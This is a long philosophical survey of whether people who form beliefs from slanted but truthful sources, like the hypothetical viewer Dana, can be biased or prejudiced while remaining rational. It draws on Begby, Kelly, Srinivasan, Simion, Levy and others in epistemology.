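Another reviewer doubts that Jonny has to treat his class as evidence. Suppose you watch people toss coins, horseshoes and other objects, each with a fancy side and a plain side. Eight of the nine green objects have landed plain side up, but seven of the ten coins have landed fancy side up. The next object is a green coin, which you could group with the green things or with the coins. The reviewer says you may ignore both groupings until you have some reason to think that one of them predicts anything. Likewise, Jonny may ignore the sex of his classmates unless he has reason to think it matters.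 If the reviewer is right, rationality would allow Jonny to form the prejudiced belief based on his class but wouldn't require it.

But the adults have given Jonny a reason by telling him that it matters. Their testimony supports the belief directly and makes the class look relevant. Begby thinks people have to adjust their beliefs to testimony unless they have contrary evidence or can discredit the source. If he is right, the same requirement applies to Dana, who gets nearly all her political evidence from other people.

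Begby also considers the objection that Solomon should have looked for more evidence. He thinks this is partly right, but that it applies to everyone. Many people believe that used-car salesmen are dishonest, for instance, but few of those people have checked. If our stereotypes are more accurate than Solomon's, that may be largely because we were lucky in what others taught us.

### Whether it is still prejudice

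Some of Begby's critics accept that Solomon may be rational but deny that he is prejudiced if so. Vinten (2025), in *On Prejudice*, defends the usual account of prejudice, which he finds in Fricker and in the psychologist Gordon Allport. Allport held that someone who can correct his mistaken judgments in light of new evidence isn't prejudiced. On this account, Solomon is only honestly mistaken before he leaves for university.

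Begby defines a prejudice as a negatively charged stereotype about a group of people. Vinten objects that this definition is too broad, because it seems to count someone as prejudiced for thinking badly of people because they belong to a neo-Nazi party. Jessie Munton, whom Vinten quotes, raises the case of a doctor who knows that her patients typically die young. Her belief is a negative generalisation about a group, but it hardly makes her prejudiced.

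Kelly also argues against Begby in a 2023 article, "Can prejudiced beliefs be rational?" Vinten reports that Kelly considers three people's attitudes to the claim that men are more violent than women. One believes it on solid evidence. Another believes it because of a bias against men and has never looked at the evidence. A third refuses to believe it despite the evidence, because she doesn't want it to be true. Begby's definition implies that the person with solid evidence is prejudiced and the one who dismisses the evidence isn't. Kelly concludes that the definition misclassifies both.

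Kelly can perhaps consistently hold that rational people can be biased and that prejudiced beliefs can't be rational, because the two words may work differently. To be prejudiced is, roughly, to prejudge, which is a fault in how someone treats evidence, while a person can be biased, or lean to one side, for many reasons. Kelly could then say that Dana is biased without being prejudiced.

The young Solomon had no way of knowing better, so many people would hesitate to call him prejudiced. They may hesitate to call Dana biased for the same reason. Kelly takes both words to be criticisms, so if Solomon's innocence means that he isn't prejudiced, Kelly has to explain why Dana is biased even though she is innocent too.

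Allport's test gives a mixed result in Dana's case. She would change her mind if someone she trusted showed her what her editors leave out, but she might reasonably dismiss the same facts if they came from a rival channel. Vinten grants that the test is too simple, because we need to know which kinds of new evidence should make someone give up a belief.

M. Giulia Napolitano, whose work Vinten discusses, distinguishes claims such as "sea turtles are long-lived" from claims such as "American barns are red". The claim about turtles is true even though many die young, because sea turtles are by nature able to live a long time. The claim about barns means only that many of them are red. Napolitano thinks that prejudices are more like the claim about turtles. Solomon believes that women are by nature bad at abstract thinking, not just that few of them do well at it.

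So besides finding out at university how clever his classmates are, he will probably learn that universities kept women out for a long time, which offers another explanation for what he saw at home. If he ignores it, he is no longer reasoning well. Napolitano doesn't think this proves that prejudice is always irrational, but it does show that people can undermine a stereotype without finding exceptions to it. Similarly, if Dana learned how her editors chose their stories, she would have reason to doubt her view of rent caps even though every report she had heard was true.

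Madva (2022), in *Shadowboxing with Social Justice Warriors*, objects that Begby isn't really writing about prejudice. Munton had made the same point. Most people take prejudice to be an objectionable attitude that involves feelings, but Begby uses the word for a kind of belief. Madva compares this to writing a book called *Problematic Emotions*, defining the emotions as a kind of belief, and then arguing that they aren't necessarily problematic.

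Feelings seem to matter more to prejudice than to bias. Ms. O believes in equality and may have no hostile feelings toward women, yet she is clearly biased against Mary. If bias also had to involve feelings, Dana would be unbiased, because she doesn't care which party is right. But given Ms. O's case, this is a weak argument that Dana is misinformed and not biased.

Madva also complains that Begby's characters live in extreme isolation from the truth. The more isolated we make them, the easier it is to accept that they are rational, but they end up no different from people whom an evil demon deceives about everything. This complaint is fair to raise about Dana too. Her case is still relevant, because Kelly needs only one possible example, but the complaint limits how much we can learn from her case about actual viewers.

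### How a belief was formed, or how it stands to the facts

The disputes about bias and prejudice both depend on whether these words describe how someone formed her beliefs or how those beliefs relate to the facts.

In *Sexist Beliefs in a Sexist World*, Brinkerhoff (2025) shows that even how someone formed a belief can be understood narrowly or broadly. She assumes that content alone doesn't make a belief sexist, and that sexist beliefs can be true. She then considers two ways in which sexism might make a belief defective. On the narrow interpretation, the belief has to rest directly on sexism, such as a wish to keep women in their place or an absorbed stereotype. On the broad one, it can be enough that the belief rests on evidence that exists because of sexism.

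Her example is Steve, a consultant visiting a surgery centre where all the men are surgeons and, say, nine out of ten women are nurses. He sees a woman called Jane in scrubs and concludes that she is probably a nurse. Steve may have no sexist wishes, but sexism helps explain why so few of the women are surgeons, and so helps explain his evidence.

By the same distinction, Dana's beliefs rest on partisanship only indirectly. She has no wish for either party to be right, but her evidence reached her because her editors were partisan. In one way the case against her beliefs is stronger than the case against Steve's, because her editors' partisanship made her evidence a worse guide to the truth. It affected what she heard about rent caps but not what rent caps do, whereas sexism affected who became a nurse, and Steve's evidence accurately reflects the result.

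Brinkerhoff also points out that evidence with a bad origin can still be good. History books contain evidence that American women didn't have the vote until 1920. That evidence exists because of sexism, but there is nothing wrong with believing it. Philosophers who favour the broad interpretation think that Steve needs stronger evidence about Jane than he would need to predict rain, because assuming that a woman isn't a surgeon can be harmful. Others deny that such harms affect what it is rational to believe. They would treat Steve's conclusion like the forecast, and they needn't find fault with Dana.

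If whether a person is biased depends on how she formed her beliefs from her own evidence, then Dana is only misinformed. One problem with this view is that it implies a prejudice can disappear as people pass it on. Suppose Solomon's grandfather despised women and decided on no evidence that they couldn't think abstractly. He taught this to his sons, who had no reason to doubt him, and they taught Solomon. The grandfather was prejudiced, but on this view Solomon isn't, although he has the same belief and may treat women the same way. For the same reason, the view implies that a party could make its supporters less biased by deceiving them more skilfully.

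Women who live with the consequences might find this hard to accept. On the Cardiff University blog, Begby contrasts prejudice with the false belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, which does no harm. One could say that Solomon's belief wrongs women without calling it prejudiced, but Begby still calls it prejudiced. According to McKenna's review of *Prejudice*, Begby thinks people with justified prejudices don't deserve moral blame for them, but we can still hold them liable for the harm.

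If being biased depends on how a person's beliefs compare with the facts, we can say that Solomon and his grandfather are both prejudiced and that Dana is biased. But one false belief isn't enough to make someone biased, so we also have to specify which patterns of error are. Otherwise, the view would imply that everyone who thought the sun went around the earth was biased.

This view also makes accusations of bias harder to use in an argument. To show that Dana was biased about rent caps, you would have to know what rent caps do, or at least how her channel's reports compared with all the evidence. Someone who disagreed with you about rent caps would probably dispute your account of either. If bias is instead a fault in reasoning, you can sometimes show that a person is biased without first settling who is right.

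McKenna suggests that we can criticise beliefs from outside without denying that they fit the evidence. If a society has forgotten a genocide, its members may have good evidence for a false picture of their past. McKenna thinks something is still wrong with their beliefs, and that it makes some sense to say something is wrong with the believers too.

Those who call Dana misinformed can agree, since calling her misinformed already criticizes her opinions. But someone who has the wrong time for one train is also misinformed. To describe Dana properly, they would have to add that she is misinformed about many things, year after year, and nearly always in ways that favor the same party. Kelly could reply that this is what he means by calling her biased.

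Even so, the disagreement is about more than words. If Dana is merely misinformed, people who reason faultlessly are free of bias however slanted their sources are, but if Kelly is right, they may still be biased. Begby rejects as "misguided and pernicious" the corresponding idea about prejudice, that people can know they are free of it just by making sure they reason correctly.

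## The view that Dana is biased and so not fully rational

Someone who is sure that Dana is biased, and just as sure that no fully rational person is biased, has to conclude that Dana isn't fully rational. That conclusion would be more convincing if we could find where she falls short.

Dana's duplicate makes this view hard to defend, because the two women think alike in every detail. If the duplicate is fully rational and Dana isn't, then two people who are exactly alike inside differ in how rational they are because of decisions in newsrooms that neither has seen. If neither woman is fully rational, perhaps because both should have looked harder for other evidence, then Dana shares her fault with nearly everyone who learns about politics from other people, including many who aren't biased.

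### The new evil demon problem

René Descartes imagined an evil demon who deceived him about everything, and asked how he could know that this wasn't happening. In 1984, the philosopher Stewart Cohen used this kind of deception to raise what philosophers call the new evil demon problem. In the version that Srinivasan discusses, Jane is an ordinary woman who believes she has hands. Her twin is a brain in a vat that is fed exactly the same experiences. The twin is wrong about her hands and almost everything else, but she thinks as carefully as Jane does and has no hint that she is being deceived. It is hard to believe that Jane is rational and the twin isn't.

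This is a problem for theories on which a justified belief has to come from a method that actually leads to the truth, because the twin's methods hardly ever do. Cohen argues that if we have every reason to think perception is reliable, its unreliability shouldn't affect our justification when we can't know about it. The same reasoning seems to apply to Dana and her channel. She is also much less deceived than the brain, since every report she hears is true.

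One reply, which Silins (2005) discusses in *Deception and Evidence*, is that the twins don't have the same evidence. Timothy Williamson's view supports this reply, since he holds that a person's evidence is what she knows. Jane knows that she has hands, but her twin knows at most that she seems to have them. Dana and her duplicate both know what the reports said. The duplicate may also know that her channel gives her a fair sample, but Dana can't know this about hers, because it is false. If so, Dana goes beyond her evidence when she treats her channel's fifteen favourable studies and ten unfavourable ones as typical of the research.

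An opponent of Kelly could therefore accept evidentialism and still find fault with Dana. But anyone who gives this reply has to accept, as Williamson does, that even thoughtful people can't always tell what their evidence includes. If they could, Dana could discover the slant just by noticing that she lacked a piece of evidence that a viewer of a fair channel would have, and she plainly can't. Williamson may be right, but it seems strange to call someone less than fully rational for a failing that she could never discover by thinking harder.

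### Srinivasan's cases

Srinivasan tries to make cases like the brain in the vat less persuasive by describing three people in more familiar kinds of trouble. She pairs each with an older example that philosophers have used against externalism about justification.

| Srinivasan's case | Older case | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Nour, who is of Arab descent, correctly senses that her host is racist but can't say how she knows | Norman, a clairvoyant, has a correct hunch that the President is in New York | A reliable ability that the person doesn't know about |
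| Charles correctly believes that his Oxford college is classist, although its Master, whom he trusts, says he is being oversensitive | Mary correctly believes that a sculpture is red, although a gallery assistant tells her that it only looks red because of a hidden light | A true belief that the person keeps despite misleading testimony |
| Radha believes that she deserves her husband's beatings, as everyone she knows tells her | The brain in the vat believes that she has hands | A false belief that fits the person's evidence |

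The usual verdict is that Norman's and Mary's beliefs are unjustified and the brain in a vat's belief is justified. Srinivasan expects the opposite verdicts on her own cases, with Nour's and Charles's beliefs justified and Radha's unjustified. But the cases in each pair seem alike in every way that should matter to an internalist. If we have to distrust one set of verdicts, Srinivasan would rather distrust the older set, because people like Radha exist and brains in vats presumably don't.

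Radha is the closest of the three to Dana. She trusts her parents, elders and friends, has never heard a contrary opinion, and has thought about the matter thoroughly. Srinivasan says Radha's situation excuses her false belief but doesn't justify it. Similarly, if you run over a neighbour's dog while backing carefully out of your drive, you may have an excuse for killing it, but not a justification.

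Srinivasan explains that all three live under bad ideology, meaning widespread false beliefs that help sustain a system of oppression, which in turn helps sustain them. She suggests that in such cases we care less about whether a person did her best than about whether the system has cut her off from the truth. She compares two explanations of why a wife does most of the housework, that the wife prefers it and that society expects it of women. Externalism allows the second, structural kind of explanation for why a belief isn't justified.

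Dana's false beliefs also have a structural explanation, since she depends on a channel that serves a party. But her case differs from Radha's in several ways. Srinivasan imagines a woman who falsely believes, on the word of her family and friends, that she deserves the last slice of cake, and suspects that internalists would be more willing to call this belief justified. Dana's beliefs about rent caps concern something more important, but they needn't help anyone to oppress her.

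Some philosophers would say that any competent adult can see, just by thinking about it, that no wife deserves a beating. If so, Radha made a mistake in her reasoning. Srinivasan finds this implausible, but either way, nobody can discover what rent caps do just by thinking about them. Dana, like the brain, also has a possible duplicate whose opinions are true. Radha has none, because no possible duplicate of her deserves to be beaten. In these respects Dana is more like the brain than like Radha.

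Readers' politics may also affect their verdicts. To test this, Srinivasan, who thinks abortion is permissible, imagines that it is wrong and that a young man called Thomas can tell that it is, though everyone around him says otherwise. She still finds his belief justified. But Thomas resembles Charles, who rejects a false consensus, rather than Radha, who accepts one. A better test for Dana's case is to reverse the politics of her channel. Anyone who finds her less rational when it favours the party they dislike should doubt their verdict.

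In *Radical Internalism*, Johnson King (2020) shares Srinivasan's political outlook but argues that some cases of bad ideology favour internalism. Alice, a white woman, senses that her black colleague Liam is sexist towards her. He replies that people often see black men as aggressive because of a stereotype, and reminds her of times when he was exceptionally polite. Suppose Alice dismisses all this without considering it, because she is sure that things are as they seem to her. Johnson King thinks her belief is then unjustified, even if Liam is in fact sexist and Alice is good at detecting sexism. This is the opposite of the verdict about Charles, although he and Alice are in the same position.

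This casts doubt on the idea that externalist verdicts become more attractive whenever bad ideology is involved, but it doesn't directly affect the verdict on Radha. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues more generally that counterexamples to one theory hardly show that a particular alternative is correct. Even if internalists are wrong about Radha, it doesn't follow that justification depends on a reliable connection to the truth.

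### From justification to rationality

Srinivasan's argument is about justification, and it may not carry over to rationality. As she notes, some externalists keep a second, internalist concept alongside justification, and Ralph Wedgwood calls his "rationality". Someone who followed Wedgwood could say that Dana's beliefs are unjustified but rational, which wouldn't support the view that she is not fully rational.

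An externalist about rationality has to decide what connection to the truth rationality requires. Srinivasan favours a version of externalism on which every justified belief is true. If every rational belief also had to be true, the listener whose honest editors happened to give her a false picture would be irrational too, although she isn't biased. So would someone who thinks a white table is red because of a hidden red light. Hughes, in *Evidence and Bias*, says that this person is no less rational than someone in the next room looking at a table that really is red. He adds that if epistemologists agree on anything, they agree that false beliefs can be rational.

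A milder version would require only that people form their beliefs in a reliable way. This seems to give the right results for Dana and the listener with honest editors, but it makes no progress with the new evil demon problem. Dana sides with the party on every question, so if the party is right half the time, her opinions are no more reliable than coin flips. The listener forms her opinions in a way that usually works, so she can be rational despite her bad luck. But the brain in the vat doesn't form beliefs reliably either, so anyone who considers Dana less than fully rational for this reason has to say the same of the brain.

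### Evidence within reach

The other option was to find a fault that Dana shares with her duplicate. Perhaps both neglect evidence they could easily have had.

Simion argues in *Resistance to Evidence and the Duty to Believe* that people have a duty to believe what their available evidence sufficiently supports, even if they haven't taken that evidence in. One of her examples is Bill, who supports President Dump and refuses to believe that he is a bad president, despite the news reports and the president's own statements. In her view, a mind that doesn't take in easily available evidence is malfunctioning, just as lungs are when they don't take in oxygen despite there being plenty around.

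On her account, a fact e is evidence for a claim p if the person is in a position to know e and

P(p | e) > P(p)

where P is probability on the person's total evidence. A further fact d defeats this evidence if she is in a position to know d and

P(p | e and d) < P(p | e)

Dana's confidence in the claim about rent caps is 88% given her channel's reports alone. It would be 50% if she also took into account that the channel's editors air the same mixture of studies whether or not the claim is true. So that fact would defeat her evidence if she were in a position to know it.

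According to Simion, though, Dana isn't in a position to know how her editors choose their stories. A newspaper on the table in front of you is available to you, but a letter under the doormat isn't. If you would have to go into another room or telephone someone to learn a fact, you are only in a position to *come to* know it. Dana would have to do a good deal more than that to learn how the stories are chosen.

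Simion also allows that people can be justified in rejecting good evidence if sources with an excellent record tell them the opposite. She discusses Alvin Goldman's example of Ben, who lives on a remote island where everyone taught him to rely on astrology. He has no access to any clue that it doesn't work, so, unlike Bill, he isn't resisting evidence. Dana is more like Ben. But Simion thinks that such cases are fairly unusual and that rejecting evidence becomes harder to justify the more access a person has to it. Many real viewers have more access than Dana.

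On Simion's account, people whose bias is in their own heads are at fault. George, for example, doesn't believe a woman who tells him the way to Glasgow Central station, because he thinks women aren't to be trusted. His prejudice may make him unable to believe her, but other people with the same cognitive capacities can, so Simion says that he should. But even if Dana is biased, Simion's account gives us no reason to think her irrational.

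In *Should have known*, Goldberg (2017) appeals instead to what other people may legitimately expect us to know. Matheson retells one of his examples in *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations*. Jackie and Jill keep a shopping list on the fridge, and each relies on the other to read it before going to the shop. Jackie doesn't read it, and believes they only need apples because the list had only apples on it three days ago. Jill has since added milk. Goldberg thinks Jackie's belief is unjustified, although it fits the evidence she has.

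He calls this normative defeat. It happens when other people are entitled to expect someone to have evidence she lacks, and her belief wouldn't be justified if she had it. Suppose people are entitled to expect voters to know what the research says about rent caps (whether voters also have a duty to vary their news sources is a separate question). If there are fifty studies and rent caps don't lead landlords to stop doing repairs, about twenty studies will support the claim that they do and thirty will count against it. If Dana knew about all fifty, her confidence in that claim would fall from 88% to about 2%, so her belief is normatively defeated.

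But on a question where the party is right, about thirty of the fifty studies would favour its side, and Dana's confidence would rise to about 98%, so her belief isn't defeated. The principle therefore makes only her mistaken opinions unjustified, although she formed all her opinions in the same way and her bias affects them all.

It is also unclear that anyone is entitled to expect so much of Dana. Simion objects that social expectations can be bad, as in places where people are supposed to believe white men but not women. Dana's neighbours may well expect her to watch the channel they all watch. Goldberg can reply that only legitimate expectations count, but then we need to know which expectations are legitimate. In his example, a lawyer, Minh, doesn't check for recent changes in the law because a trusted colleague has told him there are none. We expect lawyers to check anyway, because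 it is their job. Expecting this of every voter whose news source has a good record would be more demanding.

In *On the Epistemic Significance of Evidence You Should Have Had* (2016), Goldberg discusses cases where a person should have had further evidence, but the evidence she has misleads her about whether it exists. Dana may be in this position, since her channel gives her no hint of how much it leaves out. Alternatively, the missing studies may affect what she knows but not whether she is justified. In *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, Goldberg attributes a view like this to Gilbert Harman, who argued in 1973 that evidence people don't have can stop them from knowing something. On Harman's view, Dana might not know that the party is right even when it is, but she could still be justified in believing it.

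### Biases that nobody could notice in himself

Dana's defenders point out that she could never discover her bias by examining her own thinking. Hughes argues that this doesn't make a belief rational. He begins with psychological research, such as the finding that people who know how an election turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. He grants that some famous experiments on bias haven't replicated, and that philosophers, including Kelly, have defended some of these habits of thought as reasonable.

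But Hughes's argument doesn't depend on how biased people really are. If evidentialism is true, it is presumably true of every possible thinker, including brains in vats, so one possible counterexample is enough to refute it. Hughes imagines Blixa, whose unconscious biases often lead him to believe things his evidence doesn't support. These beliefs are irrational, but Blixa can't know this because he can't detect the biases that caused them. So people can't always know which of their beliefs are rational.

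This defeats one kind of internalism, but evidentialists can accept the result, since Blixa's beliefs don't fit his evidence. They have more trouble with what Hughes calls laundered biases. In a 2001 experiment by the psychologist Keith Payne, people were more likely to mistake a picture of a tool for a gun if they had just seen a black face. Suppose the tool looked like a gun to them. If the way things look is part of a person's evidence, then some of their evidence comes from their bias, and their belief that they saw a gun fits that evidence.

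Similarly, the bias of Dana's editors reaches her as an ordinary true report about a city where landlords stopped doing repairs. But the bias in Payne's experiment was the participants' own. Someone could reasonably hold that our own biases spoil our evidence without holding that other people's do.

The same difference matters in another of Hughes's examples, in which Blixa wants to believe that people like him. Without realising it, he looks for signs that they do and avoids signs that they don't. His belief fits the evidence he has collected, but Hughes thinks it is arguably still irrational. Evidentialists could add a rule against selecting evidence in this way, although Hughes considers that ad hoc. Such a rule wouldn't affect Dana, because she didn't choose her channel to hear what she wanted.

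Some internalists would defend Blixa by saying that nobody can blame him for biases he can't detect, and that a blameless person can't be irrational. Hughes answers with a character in a Vladimir Nabokov story who believes that clouds, trees and pebbles are exchanging messages about him. The man can't help it and deserves pity, not blame, but he is profoundly irrational. Hughes is surely right, so we can't show that Dana is rational just by showing that she is blameless. But her defenders can also point out that, unlike the man in the story, she has good evidence for her opinions.

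Hughes thinks dispositionalism, a view he takes from Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, may be better than evidentialism. On this view, a belief is rational if it comes from a disposition that leads to knowledge in a range of normal cases. The person who thinks the white table is red has a rational belief, because trusting your eyes normally leads to knowledge. Blixa's beliefs aren't rational, because his biases would give him the same beliefs whether or not they amounted to knowledge.

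Whether Dana passes the test depends on how we describe her disposition. Trusting sources with good records normally leads to knowledge, but trusting her channel about politics doesn't. The broader description seems more accurate, since she would have trusted any channel with the same record. If so, she is as rational as the person looking at the table. But in a country where most sources with good records were slanted, even the broader disposition might fail the test. So on dispositionalism, Dana can be less than fully rational only if slanted news is normal or we describe her disposition narrowly.

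### Evidence now and inquiry before

Evidentialists have a general reply to anyone who thinks Dana should have had different evidence. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, who gave evidentialism its standard formulation in 1985, wrote that "justified beliefs can result from epistemically irresponsible actions." Like Worsnip, they separate how people gather evidence from how they respond to it.

Two detectives in Simion's paper illustrate the difference between inquiring badly and responding badly to evidence. Greg is too lazy to search the crime scene properly, and concludes that nothing there points to the butler. Dave finds the butler's bloodstained gloves and written confession, but can't bring himself to believe that the butler, who is his friend, did it. An evidentialist can criticise both detectives, but only Dave's belief is at odds with his evidence. If Dana has a fault, it is more like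 Greg's poor inquiry.

Critics may feel that this is too lenient about Greg's belief. Matheson agrees that there is something wrong with such beliefs, and not only with the people who hold them, but he thinks evidentialists can accept this. He calls a belief robustly justified if it fits the person's evidence and she has been responsible in gathering evidence about it. Jackie's belief about the shopping is justified but not robustly justified.

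Matheson argues that knowledge doesn't require robust justification. Sally, who has missed a football game, does all she can to avoid hearing the score until she can watch a recording. A spiteful friend tells her anyway, so she knows the score even though she was avoiding the evidence. So evidentialists can keep their account of the justification that knowledge requires and use another term for responsible inquiry. Dana may even have robust justification, since she checked the reports she could and had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

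Inquiry also takes time. If Dana spends an hour looking up studies on rent caps, she can't spend it on policing or wind farms. Begby (2024), in *Opportunity Costs and Resource Allocation Problems*, questions the usual assumption that whether a belief is justified depends only on the relation between a person, her evidence and a claim. If the limits of her time matter too, evidentialists may be wrong to separate inquiry from justification so sharply. But this would probably support the case that Dana is rational, because relying on a source that has passed every check is a sensible way to save time.

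Kelly himself can't defend Dana by saying that only her present evidence matters, because he argues against time-slice theories in *Historical versus current time slice theories in epistemology* (2016), partly by considering reasoning that takes place over time. On a time-slice theory, as *About Time (and Place and Memory)* explains, only how things are now directly matters for whether a belief is justified now. Historical theories allow the past to matter directly as well. Dana has probably forgotten most of the studies that led to her opinion of rent caps, but on a historical theory they may still directly affect whether it is justified.

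Dana responded well to each report when she heard it, so the history of her own reasoning is as good as her duplicate's. The history of her opinions looks bad only if we also include what her editors did before the reports reached her, and historical theories needn't include that. These theories also don't have to conflict with evidentialism, since one can hold, as Brian Weatherson does, that a person's evidence itself depends on her past.

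### If each side had its own word

Much of this disagreement seems to be about what to call "rational". We could instead call a person "reasonable" if her beliefs fit her evidence, and "attuned" if her beliefs depend on the truth in the way that Nour's and Charles's do. Both sides could then agree that Dana is reasonable but not attuned, that her duplicate is both, and that the brain in the vat is as reasonable as Jane.

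Externalists and internalists could still disagree about knowledge. Srinivasan denies that their dispute over justification is merely verbal, because they disagree about which kind of justification knowledge requires. This doesn't affect Dana's false opinions, which nobody would call knowledge, but it may affect whether she knows anything about the questions on which the party happens to be right.

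They could also disagree about which quality is worth more. Srinivasan thinks nobody can get the most valuable epistemic goods by individual effort alone. Radha might reflect for years without discovering that she doesn't deserve the beatings, but she could learn it by joining a group of women who discussed their lives. The philosopher Crispin Wright argues in *Responses to Commentators* (2024) that managing one's beliefs rationally and coherently is valuable in itself, even for someone who can't reach the truth. If knowledge were the only thing of final value, he says, there would be nothing such a person ought to think.

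In *Radical epistemology, structural explanations, and epistemic weaponry*, Pettigrew (2021) replies to Srinivasan that we need more than one concept of justification. He thinks the internalist concept can help us build defences against what he calls epistemic weapons. Dana's case suggests one way it might help. If we know she is reasonable, we know that teaching her to reason better won't help and that we have to change the news she gets.

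If we distinguish being attuned from being reasonable, the claim that no fully rational person is biased splits into two. The first is that no attuned person is biased. This is close to trivial if bias is a systematic departure from the truth, although Kelly might doubt even that, since he allows that a severely biased person can be highly reliable in the right surroundings. The second is that no reasonable person is biased. This is probably what people have in mind when they expect good reasoning to keep them free of bias, and it is false if Dana is biased. People who say Dana isn't fully rational, on the grounds that she isn't attuned, have defended only the first claim. Kelly could restate his thesis as the claim that being reasonable sometimes requires a person to be biased, and they could then object only by denying that Dana is biased.

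## Whether trusting one's own political side is rational

Dana trusts her channel because its reports have turned out right whenever she has checked them. But many real viewers trust a channel partly because it is on their political side. Suppose Dana's brother, Paul, watches the same broadcasts and believes them more readily because he knows the channel supports his party. Rational people with slanted beliefs may be very common if Paul's trust is rational, but they may be rare if it isn't, even though slanted channels are common.

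### Shared values and good intentions

Rini (2017) argues in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology* that trusting your own side more is sometimes compatible with epistemic virtue. When Paul learns that a presenter supports his party, he learns that she probably shares many of his values. So he has some reason to expect her to be right, as he sees it, about questions like whether a tenant's security matters more than an owner's freedom.

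But whether rent caps lead landlords to stop doing repairs is a question of fact. Rini answers that reporting facts also involves values, because someone has to decide which facts are important enough to pass on. Worsnip agrees, but objects that a source can be good at judging which claims would matter if true without being good at judging which are true.

This objection is weak against Dana's channel, whose reports are all true. Worsnip makes another point that is stronger here. An editor might lead with crumbling stairwells because she thinks safe buildings matter more than anything else in housing. Or she might drop the story about tenants who could afford to stay because it is awkward for her party. Worsnip counts only the second choice as biased. Because Paul shares the editor's values, he has a reason to welcome the first kind of choice but not the second, and he can't tell from the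 broadcasts which kind she has made.

Worsnip also thinks Rini makes it too easy to be reasonable. A racist who believes that black people constantly lie will find them untrustworthy by his own standards, but that doesn't make it reasonable for him to ignore what they tell him. Similarly, Paul needs good grounds for thinking that people with his party's values judge well. Dana doesn't need such grounds, since her trust is based on the channel's record.

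Levy (2022), in *Bad Beliefs*, gives another reason for trusting your own side. A well-informed source may still want to exploit you, and people who share your values are less likely to. Millar (2023), in *Partisan Epistemology and Misplaced Trust*, agrees that this matters but thinks partisans give it too much weight. Suppose a conservative American wonders whether COVID-19 vaccines are safe, and hears one answer from the television host Tucker Carlson and another from Anthony Fauci, a leading government scientist. Even if he thinks Fauci dislikes conservatives, he knows Fauci has the relevant training and Carlson doesn't. Fauci's public statements also reach Democrats, so Fauci couldn't use them to mislead Republicans without misleading his own side too. The conservative might reply that Fauci would deceive his own side if it helped their cause, but then he should worry that Carlson would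 do the same.

Dana's editors support the same party as Paul, and they mislead him to help it. A shared party is therefore weaker evidence of goodwill than Levy suggests.

Millar concludes that partisans who believe misinformation are usually irrational even by their own standards, because they know that the question calls for expertise and that their favourite politicians and pundits lack it. His criticism doesn't apply to Dana, who has never had to choose between an expert and a pundit. Her channel reports the work of real housing researchers, and she hasn't heard any expert complain about which research it selects. The criticism would apply to Paul if he sided with the presenter after coming across an economist who disputed the channel's account of rent caps.

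### Altered maps and imitation experts

Levy began his book as an account of how people fall short of rationality, then changed his mind during the COVID-19 lockdowns. He now holds that people who reject climate science or vaccines are mostly responding rationally to misleading evidence. He compares them to a tourist who gets lost because pranksters have altered the map he picked up at the tourist office. If the tourist had no reason to suspect the map, there was nothing wrong with how he used it, and Dana is in much the same position.

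Much of the evidence Levy has in mind is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable other evidence is and how other people respond to it. If nobody you know worries about the climate, that is some reason to think there is little to worry about. Some philosophers object that a belief's popularity among your friends is irrelevant to its truth. Levy replies that other people's opinions are evidence, and that people consult them mainly to get things right. Levy seems right, although such evidence is weak when everyone relies on the same source, as Dana and her neighbours do.

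Levy thinks people often can't solve the problem by listening to experts, because what he calls epistemic pollution keeps them from telling who the experts are. For example, opponents of climate science set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change", whose reports copy the format of those from the similarly named United Nations panel. Drug companies worked with the publisher Elsevier to produce advertising that looked like peer-reviewed journals. Looking for conflicts of interest doesn't help much, because each side can point to real scandals on the other. Levy admits that he can't assess the arguments of Judith Curry, a climate scientist who doubts the consensus. He finds her critics more plausible, but suspects that this is partly because they are on his side.

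This explains well why people pick the wrong experts, but it doesn't show that they should be confident in the ones they pick. Woodard's *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?* reports Worsnip's reply to Levy that people who can't decide between conflicting sources should doubt or suspend judgment. That seems right for someone who has heard scientists contradict the politicians he trusts and can't tell who the real experts are. Dana faces no such conflict, so she is a better example of Levy's tourist than he is.

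Paul's case is harder, because he knows about the other party's channel and ignores it. Westfall, in *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous*, argues that this can be reasonable. Suppose a friend you know to be kind does something that looks unkind. It makes sense to look for another explanation, though you wouldn't look for one if she had done something that looked kind. Your experience of her makes the unkind appearance more likely to be misleading, so examining it is the best use of your time. Westfall uses this to support Kelly's defence of people who examine unwelcome studies more closely.

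Westfall then applies the same reasoning to sources. A student who learns about the causes of crime from her professors, and never visits racist forums, misses many arguments for the other side and so is in what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls an epistemic bubble. If she did visit the forums, and took what she read there as further proof that their members can't be trusted, she would be in what Nguyen calls an echo chamber. Westfall thinks she may be reasonable in both cases, because her professors really are more credible. On his view, avoiding or dismissing a source is reasonable when your low opinion of it is justified.

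Whether Paul passes this test depends on where he got his low opinion of the rival channel. If he has often caught it making mistakes, he may be justified in avoiding it. If he only has his own channel's word for it, his case is weaker, because a slanted channel would say the same about an honest rival. (On an externalist version of the test, which requires a person's judgments of credibility to be correct, Dana would fail too.)

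Westfall doesn't think that everyone who trusts their own political side does so rationally. He discusses QAnon, a set of conspiracy theories which claim that a cabal of satanic paedophiles plotted against Donald Trump. He says someone could in principle believe these theories rationally, most realistically a person who grew up in an isolated cult. But he sees little reason to think that actual believers were justified in trusting an anonymous forum poster who made extraordinary claims. He also stresses that he is describing how people should handle evidence, which leaves open how many of them do.

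### Loyalty and reward

Woodard grants that it could be rational to defer to people because they share your values, but she objects that few partisans do this. People usually pick up a party early in life from their parents and friends, and their values tend to follow. In one study she cites, the political scientist Paul Goren found that people's party influenced how much they valued things like equal opportunity and limited government, but that these values didn't influence their choice of party. Another political scientist, Matthew Levendusky, found that when someone's opinion on an issue no longer matched their party's, they changed the opinion in 53% of cases and changed party in only 28%.

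If Paul is like this, he defers on values as well as on facts about housing. Rini treats the presenter as a stand-in who works out what Paul's own values imply. But if the party also gave him those values, he has no independent standard for judging whether the presenter gets questions of value right.

His reasons for deferring matter too. Woodard imagines James, who believes everything his parents tell him because he wants them to love him. His parents happen to be right about everything, so his beliefs are perfectly reliable, but they aren't rational. Woodard thinks partisans who defer out of loyalty are like James, except that their sources are less reliable. Dana, by contrast, has a good reason for trusting a bad source. But she got the channel from her parents, and if she would have kept trusting it after her checks had failed, she is more like James than she appears.

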